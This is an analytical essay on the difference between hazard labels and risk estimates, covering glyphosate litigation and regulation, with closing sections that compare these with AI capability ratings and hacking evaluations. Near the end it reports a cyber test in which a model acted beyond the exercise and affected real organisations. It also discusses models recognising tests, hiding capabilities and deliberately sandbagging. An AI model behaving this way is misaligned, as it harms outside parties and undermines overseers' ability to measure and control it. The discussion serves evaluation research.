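An agency can publish a hazard label and a safe dose together. In July 2023 IARC classified the sweetener aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", and on the same day a joint committee of WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization kept its acceptable daily intake at 40 mg per kg of body weight. For a 70 kg adult that is 2,800 mg a day, or more than nine cans of diet drink if each contains 300 mg. People who heard both findings could work out that an occasional can was well within the limit. The glyphosate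 classification in 2015 came with no such figure. But news of the aspartame label had leaked about two weeks earlier, so many people will have heard about the hazard before they heard about the intake limit.

BfR's risk profiles separate the things people confuse. According to Maxim and colleagues, the profiles are tables with separate rows for who is affected, how probable harm is after exposure, how severe it is, how good the data are, and what consumers can do to control the risk. IARC would need a body like JMPR to fill in the rows on probability and severity.

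All the experiments on IARC's label described here were about phones, and the results may not carry over to glyphosate. Most people own and like a phone, which gives them a reason to play down a warning, but few feel that way about a weedkiller that somebody else sprays on their food. The glyphosate label also uses "probably", which is stronger than the "possibly" used for phones. Both differences suggest that the glyphosate label would alarm people more than the phone label did, but not that people would understand it any worse.

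### Experts and officials

In 2005 and 2006 BfR had researchers examine whether lay people distinguish between "hazard" and "risk". They surveyed users of BfR's website, who presumably take more interest in the subject than most people. BfR's *Evaluation on communication about the differences between "hazard" and "risk"* (2009) reports that the distinction hardly mattered to these users unless somebody drew their attention to it.

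For a companion study, researchers held interviews and focus groups with 53 experts who work on risk assessments at German authorities, companies, and environmental and consumer organisations. The experts used "hazard" and "risk" very differently, depending on their interests. BfR's *"Risk" or "hazard"?* (2010) reports that some did so on purpose, choosing whichever term made a danger sound small or large. Better definitions would not help with experts who blur the words deliberately.

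BfR concluded that agencies should keep the strict definitions of hazard and risk for expert panels and give the public clear results without relying on those terms. Freudenstein and colleagues would rather teach the public the difference, and so would the EU, whose rules have called for better explanations of it since 2021. BfR has the better case, because the experiments suggest that people can learn what IARC does and stay just as worried, and because someone deciding whether to buy a weedkiller needs to know how much harm it is likely to do rather than which term applies.

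Maxim and colleagues warn experts against blaming every disagreement on ignorance. They cite researchers who think that scientists often misunderstand the public, which may care about who bears a risk and whether the authorities deserve trust. Someone who rejects glyphosate for such reasons has not necessarily misread anything. But few people know enough about the institutions to compare their findings. In a 2019 survey that the review cites, only 19% of EU citizens knew that the EU has a separate institution for scientific advice on food safety, so the other 81% are unlikely to have known that EFSA and IARC have different jobs.

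Scientific training does not remove the uncertainty about dose. In *Chemical risk and safety awareness, perception, and practices*, 237 workers in Italian research laboratories were asked whether they agreed that carcinogens which do not damage DNA have a threshold dose below which they cause no tumours. Just under half agreed, about a quarter disagreed and the rest were unsure. That is a poor result if the statement is textbook knowledge, but some of those who disagreed may have had good reasons, since scientists such as Saracci doubt that such thresholds protect whole populations.

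The distinction between "hazard" and "risk" is unclear even in law. *Food Risk Analysis*, a study of EU food legislation, describes the distinction as problematic ever since the two words entered that legislation more than 20 years ago.

Official agencies make these mistakes too. Germany's radiation protection office welcomes IARC's change of title from "risks" to "hazards" and is otherwise careful about the difference, but it explains that "hazard" refers to the strength of the evidence that an agent is a carcinogen (BfS, 2025). An agent can be a serious hazard even while the evidence on it is still weak. Australia's radiation protection agency wrongly calls IARC's evaluation a "risk assessment" in *Generalisation increases risk perception for all sources of electromagnetic fields* (ARPANSA, 2023), its summary of the 629-person experiment on how people misread IARC's phone label.

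## What laws, courts and treaties do with a hazard label

A lawmaker who attaches a duty or a ban to a hazard label may know what the label means and have decided not to wait for an estimate of risk. This is different from an official mistakenly calling a hazard assessment a risk assessment. California and the European Union both have laws that attach duties or bans to hazard labels. Under these laws, the dispute over glyphosate's cancer category was also about what companies could sell and what they had to tell their customers.

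### How glyphosate reached California's list

In 1986 California's voters passed Proposition 65, which requires the state to publish a list of chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer". The Ninth Circuit's *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, explains how IARC's finding put glyphosate on the list and what followed:

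1. The law requires the list to include substances that IARC lists as human or animal carcinogens. IARC's 2015 classification of glyphosate qualified.
2. OEHHA, the state agency that keeps the list, announced in September 2015 that it would add glyphosate, and did so on 7 July 2017.
3. Twelve months after a listing, businesses with ten or more employees must warn people before exposing them to the chemical. The penalty is up to $2,500 a day for each violation.
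4. A business need not warn if it can prove that the exposure poses no significant risk, by the benchmark that OEHHA used to calculate its limit.

OEHHA had to list glyphosate, because its role is only "ministerial" when a chemical reaches the list through IARC. The agency had itself assessed glyphosate in drinking water twice, most recently in 2007, and both times found it unlikely to be a cancer hazard. Monsanto challenged the listing in the state's courts and lost.

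This could have happened even if everyone had read IARC correctly. According to the law's preamble, state agencies had failed to protect people from hazardous chemicals, which may be why the law gives those agencies so little discretion.

Risk matters only at the fourth step, where the business has to prove that its product poses no significant risk. Most food companies could probably have done so, since the intakes from food calculated earlier are far below California's limit. But private citizens can sue to enforce the law, even after the state's attorney general has told them that their case has no merit. Farm groups and Monsanto complained that they had to either print a warning they believed false or face the cost of defending such suits. The hazard label could therefore put pressure on companies even when their products met the state's own standard.

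### Five versions of a warning

California's standard warning says that a product can expose customers to a chemical "known to the State of California to cause cancer", whereas IARC classified glyphosate as "probably" carcinogenic. In this law, "known" means little more than that the chemical is on the state's list, but few shoppers would guess that. The warning therefore overstated the strength of the evidence and left out the size of the risk.

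The farm groups and Monsanto sued in federal court in November 2017. They argued that the First Amendment right to free speech protects businesses from having to convey a message they reject. US courts readily allow a government to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. For any other disclosure, the government must show that the requirement directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. A district judge blocked the glyphosate warning in February 2018, more than four months before it would have become mandatory.

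California then proposed one rewording after another:

| Version | What it told customers | Main objection from the courts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warning | Glyphosate is "known" to the state to cause cancer | Customers would not understand the legal meaning of "known" |
| First alternative, 2018 | State law lists glyphosate as causing cancer | The message was essentially the same |
| Second alternative, 2018 | IARC found a cancer hazard, and EPA tentatively found none | It implied that the two sides had equal support, or that IARC had more |
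| Third alternative, 2019 | Glyphosate is "known" to cause cancer because of IARC's finding, but EPA disagrees | It still used "known" and favoured one side |
| OEHHA's version, 2022 | IARC says "probably", EPA and others say "not likely", and risk depends on exposure | It still suggested that glyphosate was unsafe |

In November 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that California could not compel businesses to give the warning in any of these forms. The majority's main reason was the scientific disagreement. It found IARC "essentially alone" in its view, and held that a warning is controversial if it "elevates one side of a legitimately unresolved scientific debate". The state could still publish its opinion on its website or advertise it, and glyphosate stayed on the list.

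The judges knew the difference between hazard and risk. They recognised that IARC had found a cancer hazard and that other regulators had found none, so they treated the dispute as more than a confusion of terms. But they also objected to the word "risk" in OEHHA's version because, they said, no agency had found that glyphosate poses a cancer risk. This objection is unconvincing. The sentence containing the word explained that a person's risk depends on the level and duration of exposure, which a hazard label leaves out. OEHHA had also estimated the cancer risk from a given dose when it set its limit.

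The majority accepted that every sentence of OEHHA's version might be true, but objected to the overall impression it would leave. It cited an earlier case in which San Francisco wanted phone shops to hand out a sheet saying, correctly, that the World Health Organization had classified radio waves as a possible carcinogen. The courts stopped the city, reasoning that customers would conclude that phones were dangerous. The appeals court did not rely on a customer survey in either case, and in the glyphosate case it held that none was needed. The phone experiments described earlier partly support the court's prediction, since readers of IARC's press release overestimated the danger and explanations did little to calm them. But those experiments did not test a text that put a second agency's contrary finding beside IARC's.

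In dissent, Judge Mary Schroeder thought the warning's five accurate sentences were factual enough. She pointed out that any product warning conflicts with the maker's wish to sell, so the maker's disagreement shows little. She also objected that the majority relied on EPA's cancer finding, which the same court had struck down the year before, and warned that companies can pay for studies to create a controversy. The majority answered that nobody had manufactured the glyphosate controversy. That may be true, but her warning applies to other chemicals. In 2022 the court had upheld an order against a warning about acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, although EPA, IARC and the US National Toxicology Program had all classified it as some kind of carcinogen.

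### The EU's cut-off rule

The EU's pesticide law, Regulation 1107/2009, attaches a much heavier consequence to a hazard category. The EU may not approve an active substance that belongs in Category 1A, for known human carcinogens, or Category 1B, for presumed ones. Category 1A depends largely on evidence from people, and Category 1B largely on evidence from animals. Category 2, for suspected carcinogens, does not trigger the ban.

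The law makes an exception if human exposure is negligible, but it defines "negligible" strictly. The product must be used in a closed system or in other conditions that exclude contact with humans, and residues in food must not exceed a default limit, normally 0.01 mg per kg. Glyphosate could not meet these conditions as it is now used, because farmers spray it in open fields and the EU allows residues of up to 10 mg per kg on wheat, a thousand times the default. A separate provision allows approval for up to five years when nothing else can control a serious danger to plant health, but it does not cover Category 1A carcinogens, or Category 1B carcinogens that have no safe threshold.

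If ECHA's committee had put glyphosate in Category 1B in 2022, the Commission could not have renewed the approval in the ordinary way, however small EFSA estimated the risk to be. A substance not placed in that category must still pass EFSA's risk assessment. IARC's label does not restrict renewal in this way in the EU, where ECHA applies the EU's own criteria to the evidence.

EU law makes regulators settle the hazard first, and a finding that glyphosate was a probable carcinogen would ordinarily have barred its approval. Regulators could not have agreed with IARC, put glyphosate in the corresponding EU category and then approved it because the risk was low, which is a serious problem for the usual explanation of the dispute. The arguments over a handful of mouse tumours were therefore also about whether farmers could keep using the weedkiller.

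Exposure estimates assume that farmers follow the instructions, so a ban has the practical advantage of protecting people even when they don't. But the rule applies regardless of potency, so a Category 1B classification would bar even a weak carcinogen, which glyphosate would be by the earlier rough calculation.

### Hazard and causation in the Roundup lawsuits

A court that awards damages needs to know more than whether a substance is hazardous. Thousands of people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma have sued Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018. In July of that year Vince Chhabria, the judge in charge of the federal cases, had to decide whether the plaintiffs had enough scientific evidence to go to trial. Their claims involved three separate questions:

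1. Can glyphosate cause cancer at some dose? This is the question of hazard, which IARC had answered.
2. Can it cause non-Hodgkin lymphoma at doses that people realistically encounter? Lawyers call this general causation.
3. Did it cause the illness of the person who is suing? This is specific causation.

Plaintiffs have to prove the second and third points, and Chhabria held that they could not do so by citing IARC's classification. The standard of proof also differs, because a plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not, whereas IARC gives "probably" no numerical meaning.

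Chhabria thought the evidence of general causation was rather weak, but he let three of the plaintiffs' experts, including Portier, testify because a jury could reasonably accept their conclusions from the studies. In March 2019 the first federal jury to hear such a case found that Roundup had been a substantial factor in causing a Californian man's lymphoma. That verdict went well beyond IARC's finding and depended on evidence about the man's exposure and medical history.

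### Who controls the label

The Supreme Court later considered a different question in the case of John Durnell. He had used Roundup for two decades when he was diagnosed with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, according to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026). A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had failed to warn him about cancer.

On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two, as Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, reports. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026) summarises the majority's reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

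1. Federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements that differ from the federal ones.
2. When EPA registers a pesticide and approves its label, the contents of that label become a federal requirement.
3. EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning.
4. Durnell's claim would have required Monsanto to add one, so federal law overrides it.

The argument does not depend on whether glyphosate causes cancer. The Court decided that EPA controls the label, but did not find that Roundup is safe.

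The ruling makes EPA's own view of the hazard more important. In 2019 the agency said it would not approve a glyphosate label bearing a Proposition 65 warning, because it considered the warning false and misleading. If EPA changes its view of the cancer evidence in its new assessment, it could require a warning that a state jury no longer can.

The ruling also weakened the position of plaintiffs who were waiting for a judge to approve a nationwide settlement. A Missouri judge approved it on 20 November 2026, and Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades, according to *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (Lieb, 2026). The settlement covers Roundup users who have non-Hodgkin lymphoma and those diagnosed later. Average payments range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used the product, their age at diagnosis and how ill they are. The decision could still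 be appealed.

Bayer agreed to pay this sum while denying that Roundup causes cancer. Both sides had reasons to settle that did not depend on whether it does. Bayer wanted to limit its legal costs, and the judge saw a risk that it would file for bankruptcy protection if he rejected the deal. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the plaintiffs were more likely to end up with nothing.

### A treaty list that is not a ban

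Under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty with 167 parties, governments jointly decide which chemicals to list in Annex III. Each country then declares whether it will accept imports of a listed chemical, and exporting countries must make sure their exporters respect that decision, a procedure called prior informed consent. Listing does not ban a chemical, because a country can consent to imports and go on using it.

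A listing reflects governments' regulatory decisions as well as the chemical's hazard. A committee of government-appointed experts normally recommends a chemical for listing after governments in at least two regions have banned or severely restricted it. A listing therefore indicates that some governments consider the chemical too dangerous to use freely. The treaty's parties then decide by consensus, so a single government can block the listing.

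The best-known chemical blocked from listing under the Rotterdam Convention is chrysotile, or white asbestos, which IARC places in Group 1. The parties agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria for listing. The Convention's official record shows that they considered listing it at nine meetings between 2006 and 2023. They again failed to list it in 2025, when six parties objected, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

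Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe and India objected in 2013, 2017, 2019 and 2023. Their public reason was usually the science:

- In 2013 all five claimed that there was no scientific evidence of the hazard, according to Kazan-Allen (2013), in *Rotterdam Convention 2013*, a campaigner's account of the meeting. A co-chair of the talks also reported that the opponents of listing chrysotile or the weedkiller paraquat had concerns about alternatives and trade.
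- In 2017 the same five and Syria blocked the listing, as Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances* reports.
- In 2019 the five, joined by Syria and Pakistan, cited a lack of new evidence that chrysotile harms health or the environment, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 May 2019* (2019). WHO replied at the same meeting that all forms of asbestos cause cancer in humans.
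- In 2023 the five and Pakistan objected again, according to Kazan-Allen, in *UN Convention Defiled*.

None of these reasons is that people would mistake the listing for a ban. The 2013 concern about trade comes closest, but a producer can lose customers even when everyone understands that a listing is not a ban. Some of the objectors mine chrysotile, and observers at the meetings have long suspected them of protecting their industries. The claim about missing evidence is hard to take seriously, because WHO and IARC both regard chrysotile as an established human carcinogen.

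The fear is explicit in the case of pesticides. The United Nations' *Draft report of the Conference of the Parties to the Rotterdam Convention* (2025) records objections to listing paraquat and another weedkiller, acetochlor. Some of the objectors acknowledged that a listing was not a ban, but they expected it to act as a barrier to trade or to raise farmers' costs. Brazil described how this could happen:

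1. Guidelines from WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization count any pesticide in Annex III as "highly hazardous".
2. Private certification schemes, which set standards for crops such as coffee and bananas, use that category to decide what growers may spray.
3. A farmer who uses a listed pesticide may then lose certification, and with it some buyers.

*The Rotterdam Convention*, a 2023 brief by the campaign group Pesticide Action Network UK, disputes this. It points out that all nine major schemes had already prohibited paraquat, which the treaty has never listed. It adds that the schemes often allow exceptions and cover between 2% and 27% of the market for any one commodity. The EU's delegates also cited a study that found no conclusive evidence that listings affect pesticide prices or trade.

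These are good reasons to doubt that blocking paraquat's listing protects anybody's exports, but they don't rule out an effect for other pesticides. The same brief shows that several schemes still allowed limited use of the fungicide iprodione, so listing it might have led some of them to tighten their rules.

The case of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, suggests that fear of an unofficial ban doesn't fully explain why countries oppose listings. In 2025 governments agreed to eliminate it, with temporary exemptions, under the Stockholm Convention. Days later, the parties to the Rotterdam Convention failed to agree even to share information when trading it. An actual ban was already on its way, so few people could have worried that a listing would make the insecticide look banned. Russia opposed the listing and denied that the chemical met the criteria.

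In response to Brazil's complaint, the parties invited the two UN agencies' joint panel on pesticide management to discuss whether a listing should count towards the "highly hazardous" category. If certifiers already know that a listing is not a ban, changing the guideline for that category would help more than explaining the treaty to them again.

### Deliberate rules and misreadings

One way to sort these cases is by whether a clear explanation of the label would have changed the outcome. An explanation can correct a misreading, but it cannot change a rule that lawmakers adopted deliberately.

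| Case | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 65 listing | IARC's category obliged California to list glyphosate | Deliberate rule |
| Proposition 65 warning | "Probably" became "known" | Deliberate rule likely to cause misreadings |
| EU cut-off rule | Category 1A or 1B would ordinarily bar a pesticide | Deliberate rule |
| Chhabria's decision, 2018 | The judge required more than a hazard finding | Neither |
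| *Durnell* and the settlement | Label law and legal costs decided the outcome | Neither, but easy to misread |
| Certification schemes | A treaty listing can count against a pesticide | Mostly deliberate rules |
| Chrysotile | Objectors disputed the evidence of harm | Neither |

Certification schemes are the hardest to classify. A scheme's organizers might prohibit every listed pesticide, and decertify farmers who use one, either because they want strict standards or because they mistakenly believe the treaty requires the prohibition.

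People can also deliberately base a law on a hazard label while misunderstanding what the label means. Some of the Californians who voted in 1986 to rely on IARC's findings may have thought that the agency measured risk, because its series still had the word "risk" in its title.

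## How far an AI capability rating resembles a hazard label

AI companies and governments now rate models by capabilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Extra duties apply once a model reaches a set level of ability, known as a capability threshold. A capability rating can be correct even when harm is unlikely, just as an IARC category can. The vocabulary is similar too, because researchers worried about dangerous AI took their terms from the study of accidents in hazardous industries.

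### The risk equation

An early source for this vocabulary in AI research is a "notional equation" that Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, set out:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the division of risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability with a chemical plant that might leak. Its owners can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building the plant far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika sort AI safety research the same way. Alignment research, which tries to rid models of dangerous goals and habits, reduces the hazard. Monitoring reduces exposure, and making systems robust against attacks and unusual situations reduces vulnerability.

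Nobody can put numbers into this equation and multiply them. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain that "×" only indicates that the terms interact, so, as with EPA's simpler formula, halving the exposure need not halve the risk. Their longer version divides the result by people's ability to cope with an accident. If people could not cope at all, the divisor would be zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk would be "limitlessly great". This is a weakness of the notation, because it makes every such danger infinitely bad, however improbable, and so gives no help in choosing which to deal with first.

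Their "hazard" also covers more than IARC's does, since it includes how severe and how common a hazard is.

A year later, in *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) used the same three terms but focused more on how a system tends to behave than on its skills. They defined hazards as the attributes that might make an AI system intrinsically dangerous. They were most worried about systems that act as agents, plan far ahead and have "strategic awareness", an understanding of the world in terms of power and influence. They called these attributes together "Property X". They argued that a system becomes dangerous when it has a lot of Property X and is highly capable. They compared this with power generation, which harms the climate only if there is a lot of it and much of it emits carbon.

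Matteucci and colleagues admitted that Property X had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it directly. They rated several systems themselves, from "None/Low" for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to "High" for Gato, which could handle many kinds of task. They expected other experts to give similar ratings but did not test this. That expectation looks optimistic, because experts in the glyphosate dispute had detailed written criteria and still could not agree about mouse tumours. ChatGPT's rating is also out of date. It got "Low/Medium" in 2023 because it had no agency and did no strategic planning, but its developer, OpenAI, now has models that can plan and carry out a cyberattack without human help.

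### Current thresholds

Both papers were proposals. The ratings that now carry duties come from the companies themselves and from the European Union.

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. In its 2025 version, "High" is for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and such models need adequate safeguards before release. "Critical" is for models that could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, and these need safeguards during development as well. A model can reach the Critical level for hacking in either of two ways, according to OpenAI:

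- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every degree of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's levels rank what a model can do, so a model rated Critical is more capable than one rated High. In this respect they are closer to the potency bands that Doe and colleagues proposed for carcinogens than to IARC's groups, which rank the strength of the evidence.

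OpenAI and IARC also respond to uncertainty differently. While OpenAI was still testing its Astra model, it wrote that it could not "rule out" the Critical level, so it tested its safeguards more heavily. IARC would need positive evidence before moving an agent into a higher group.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new chemical or biological weapons. It had recently updated both, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. IARC also revises its rules, but it brings in outside experts to apply them, whereas Anthropic writes its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them.

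In November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. IARC's method has no equivalent, because a working group evaluates an agent that already exists.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines risk in the usual way, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The first International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by some 30 countries, did the same in 2025. Yet the Act classifies general-purpose models as having "systemic risk" mainly because of their capabilities. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate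 a model on its own initiative and may then consider how many people and businesses use it, so exposure can play some part.

The amount of computing is only a proxy for a model's ability, and ability is only one part of the risk. The name of the class therefore calls a hazard a "risk", as the old title of IARC's Monographs did. But the legal effect is much milder than that of the EU's cut-off rule for pesticides, because companies may still sell a model in the class. They must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They can also try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no such risk despite its abilities. Here a hazard finding leads to a risk assessment, which is one of the two responses that IARC recommends.

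### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed.

The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the help of a security firm. AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find in earlier tests, but it planted none in this one. It observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen before in its simulated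 networks.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The "five hours" in the headlines was the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the test network, and some news coverage compared the two figures as if the model had done five months of human work.

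Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence of a high success rate on this network. If the true rate were below about 78%, the chance of succeeding 12 times in a row would be less than 5%. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical, since they meet the second description above.

The test conditions described in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) limit what we can conclude from it. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started as an attacker who already has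 a foothold.

The test therefore bears very unevenly on the terms of the risk equation:

| Term | What the test shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The models can find their own way through a well-protected network | Whether they could get in from outside, and how far their abilities go |
| Exposure | An attempt is cheap for anyone who has an unrestricted model | Who can get one, and whom they would attack |
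| Vulnerability | Good automated protection was not enough in this network | Whether defenders would notice and stop an attack, and how many real networks are weaker |

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a better-equipped model might do more. But the setup error may have made the results too high, since a model that had to break in from outside might do worse. AISI plans to test starting inside and starting outside separately.

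Exposure depends mostly on decisions OpenAI made after the test. It released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and offers a more permissive version only to approved security specialists, whose use it monitors. These measures are meant to control who can use the model for hacking, and they do not change its underlying ability. The test did not cover whether a determined user could get around them.

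The test's most important gap on vulnerability is that it has no security team. Staff at a real company might notice strange activity during the 15 hours of a typical run, but the test cannot measure how often they would.

### A low rating for a capable model

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rates some of the most capable models in existence as low risk. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic gave a low rating again in November, when it released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

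These ratings and OpenAI's "Critical" concern different dangers as well as different models, so the contrast between them is not the one between IARC and JMPR, with a serious hazard on one side and a small risk on the other. OpenAI's rating is about what people could do to computer networks with its models, while Anthropic's ratings are about the catastrophic harm that its own models might cause through their behaviour. Both companies could be right, and neither's ratings measure how much damage criminals will do with a hacking model.

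A closer parallel comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and has examined Anthropic's claims about the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements concern the same company, models and danger, but answer different questions. The common explanation of the glyphosate dispute therefore fits this case well, although it fits IARC and EFSA badly.

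The August report shows what a risk assessment adds to a capability rating. In it, Anthropic argues that the risk from misalignment is low, using claims about ability, behaviour and protection. One claim about ability is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", and one about behaviour is that severe misalignment has very probably not escaped Anthropic's notice. The protections include monitoring and restrictions on what the models can reach.

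METR had reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This makes the rating much less durable than JMPR's conclusion about glyphosate in food, which rests largely on how little glyphosate people eat. That amount is unlikely to rise a thousandfold, but if Anthropic's rating rests on what its models cannot yet do, each new model could overturn it.

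### Likenesses and differences

A capability rating and a chemical hazard label both omit the likelihood of harm. Otherwise they differ a good deal:

| Feature | Chemical hazard label | AI capability rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the likelihood of harm | No | No |
| Ranks | Strength of evidence, in IARC's case | Level of ability |
| What testers examine | A substance with fixed properties | A model with particular tools, instructions and time |
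| Exposure | Usually changes over years | Can change overnight |
| Users' intentions | Seldom matter | Often decide whether there is harm |
| The agent's own tendencies | None | Can cause harm that no user intended |
| Dose-response curve | Sometimes available | None that links use to harm |

Toxicologists give mice far more glyphosate than anyone eats, and AISI removes safeguards that ordinary users face, in both cases to find out whether harm is possible at all. AISI's test also resembles a test of pure glyphosate rather than Roundup, the formulated product sold to the public. But Roundup's added ingredients may make it more harmful than glyphosate alone, while the safeguards added to a public AI system should make it less harmful than the version AISI tested.

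### Measuring an ability

The measured ability of an AI model depends on how hard the testers try, whereas glyphosate is the same molecule in every laboratory. In the spring of 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on an easier simulated network that takes 32 steps to capture. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected a larger budget to bring further progress.

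A failed test is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol never captured Zero Energy, but AISI notes that it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Mythos Preview failed another AISI test, on a network that controls industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. It never reached the industrial equipment, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking it.

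The choice of test matters as well. Irregular, a security company, gave GPT-6 Astra three sets of hacking problems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these results for the set that uses real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra captured Zero Energy in every run it finished, but it solved none of the Elite problems. Someone who saw only the Elite row would think the two models equally harmless. Both models also did better on the Hard problems than on the Medium ones, so the problems that testers find harder are not always harder for the models.

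Toxicologists can also underestimate a hazard, because small experiments can miss weak carcinogens, but the problem is worse for AI ratings. A larger experiment only reveals what glyphosate already does, whereas better tools can make an AI model more capable. People outside the laboratory can build such tools after testing ends, so a rating may become too low even if the model itself has not changed.

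### Exposure and intentions

Exposure to a weedkiller changes as farmers buy more of it or spray it on new crops, but exposure to an AI capability can change in a day if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take it back. In tests that AISI ran in 2025, models with public weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and the gap was narrower in later tests. If a lag of 6 to 10 months applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, a model of similar ability would become available to download between May and September 2027. This estimate is rough, because AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the sharp advances of 2026.

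Exposure can also rise without anyone noticing. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to catch dangerous requests about known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The company then raised its earlier assessment of that risk, although the models had not become more capable. An exposure estimate for farm workers is likewise too low if it assumes they wore gloves and they did not.

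Much of the concern about hacking models is about what Hendrycks and Mazeika call a "threat", a hazard combined with an intent to exploit a vulnerability, whereas people who spray glyphosate are not trying to give anyone cancer. Intent changes how one should estimate the risk. Average exposure is a reasonable starting point for residues in bread, because nobody directs the residues at the people most sensitive to them. Attackers look for the weakest networks, so the average network's defences are a poor guide to how much harm attackers will do.

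Users' intentions can also reduce the risk. AISI calls hacking ability "dual use" because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. The hazardous capability can then reduce vulnerability. A carcinogen has no comparable effect, and glyphosate's usefulness to farmers doesn't protect anyone from cancer.

### A model's own tendencies

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. In the summer of 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had switched off the safeguards and left internet access on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

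A hacking score would not have predicted this, because it measures whether a model can reach a target, and the incident concerned which targets the model chose. This supports the view of Matteucci and colleagues that part of the hazard lies in a system's behaviour and not only in its skills. But the incident also shows that behaviour and exposure are closely linked, because the model could reach outsiders only through the internet connection. AISI has since stopped leaving internet access on by default in its hacking tests, and access was off throughout the Zero Energy test.

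A model's tendencies also make its ability harder to measure. A rat cannot recognise which experiment it is in and grow fewer tumours in response. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger covert capabilities. It also considers "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, so a low score could understate what the model can do.

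### No dose-response curve

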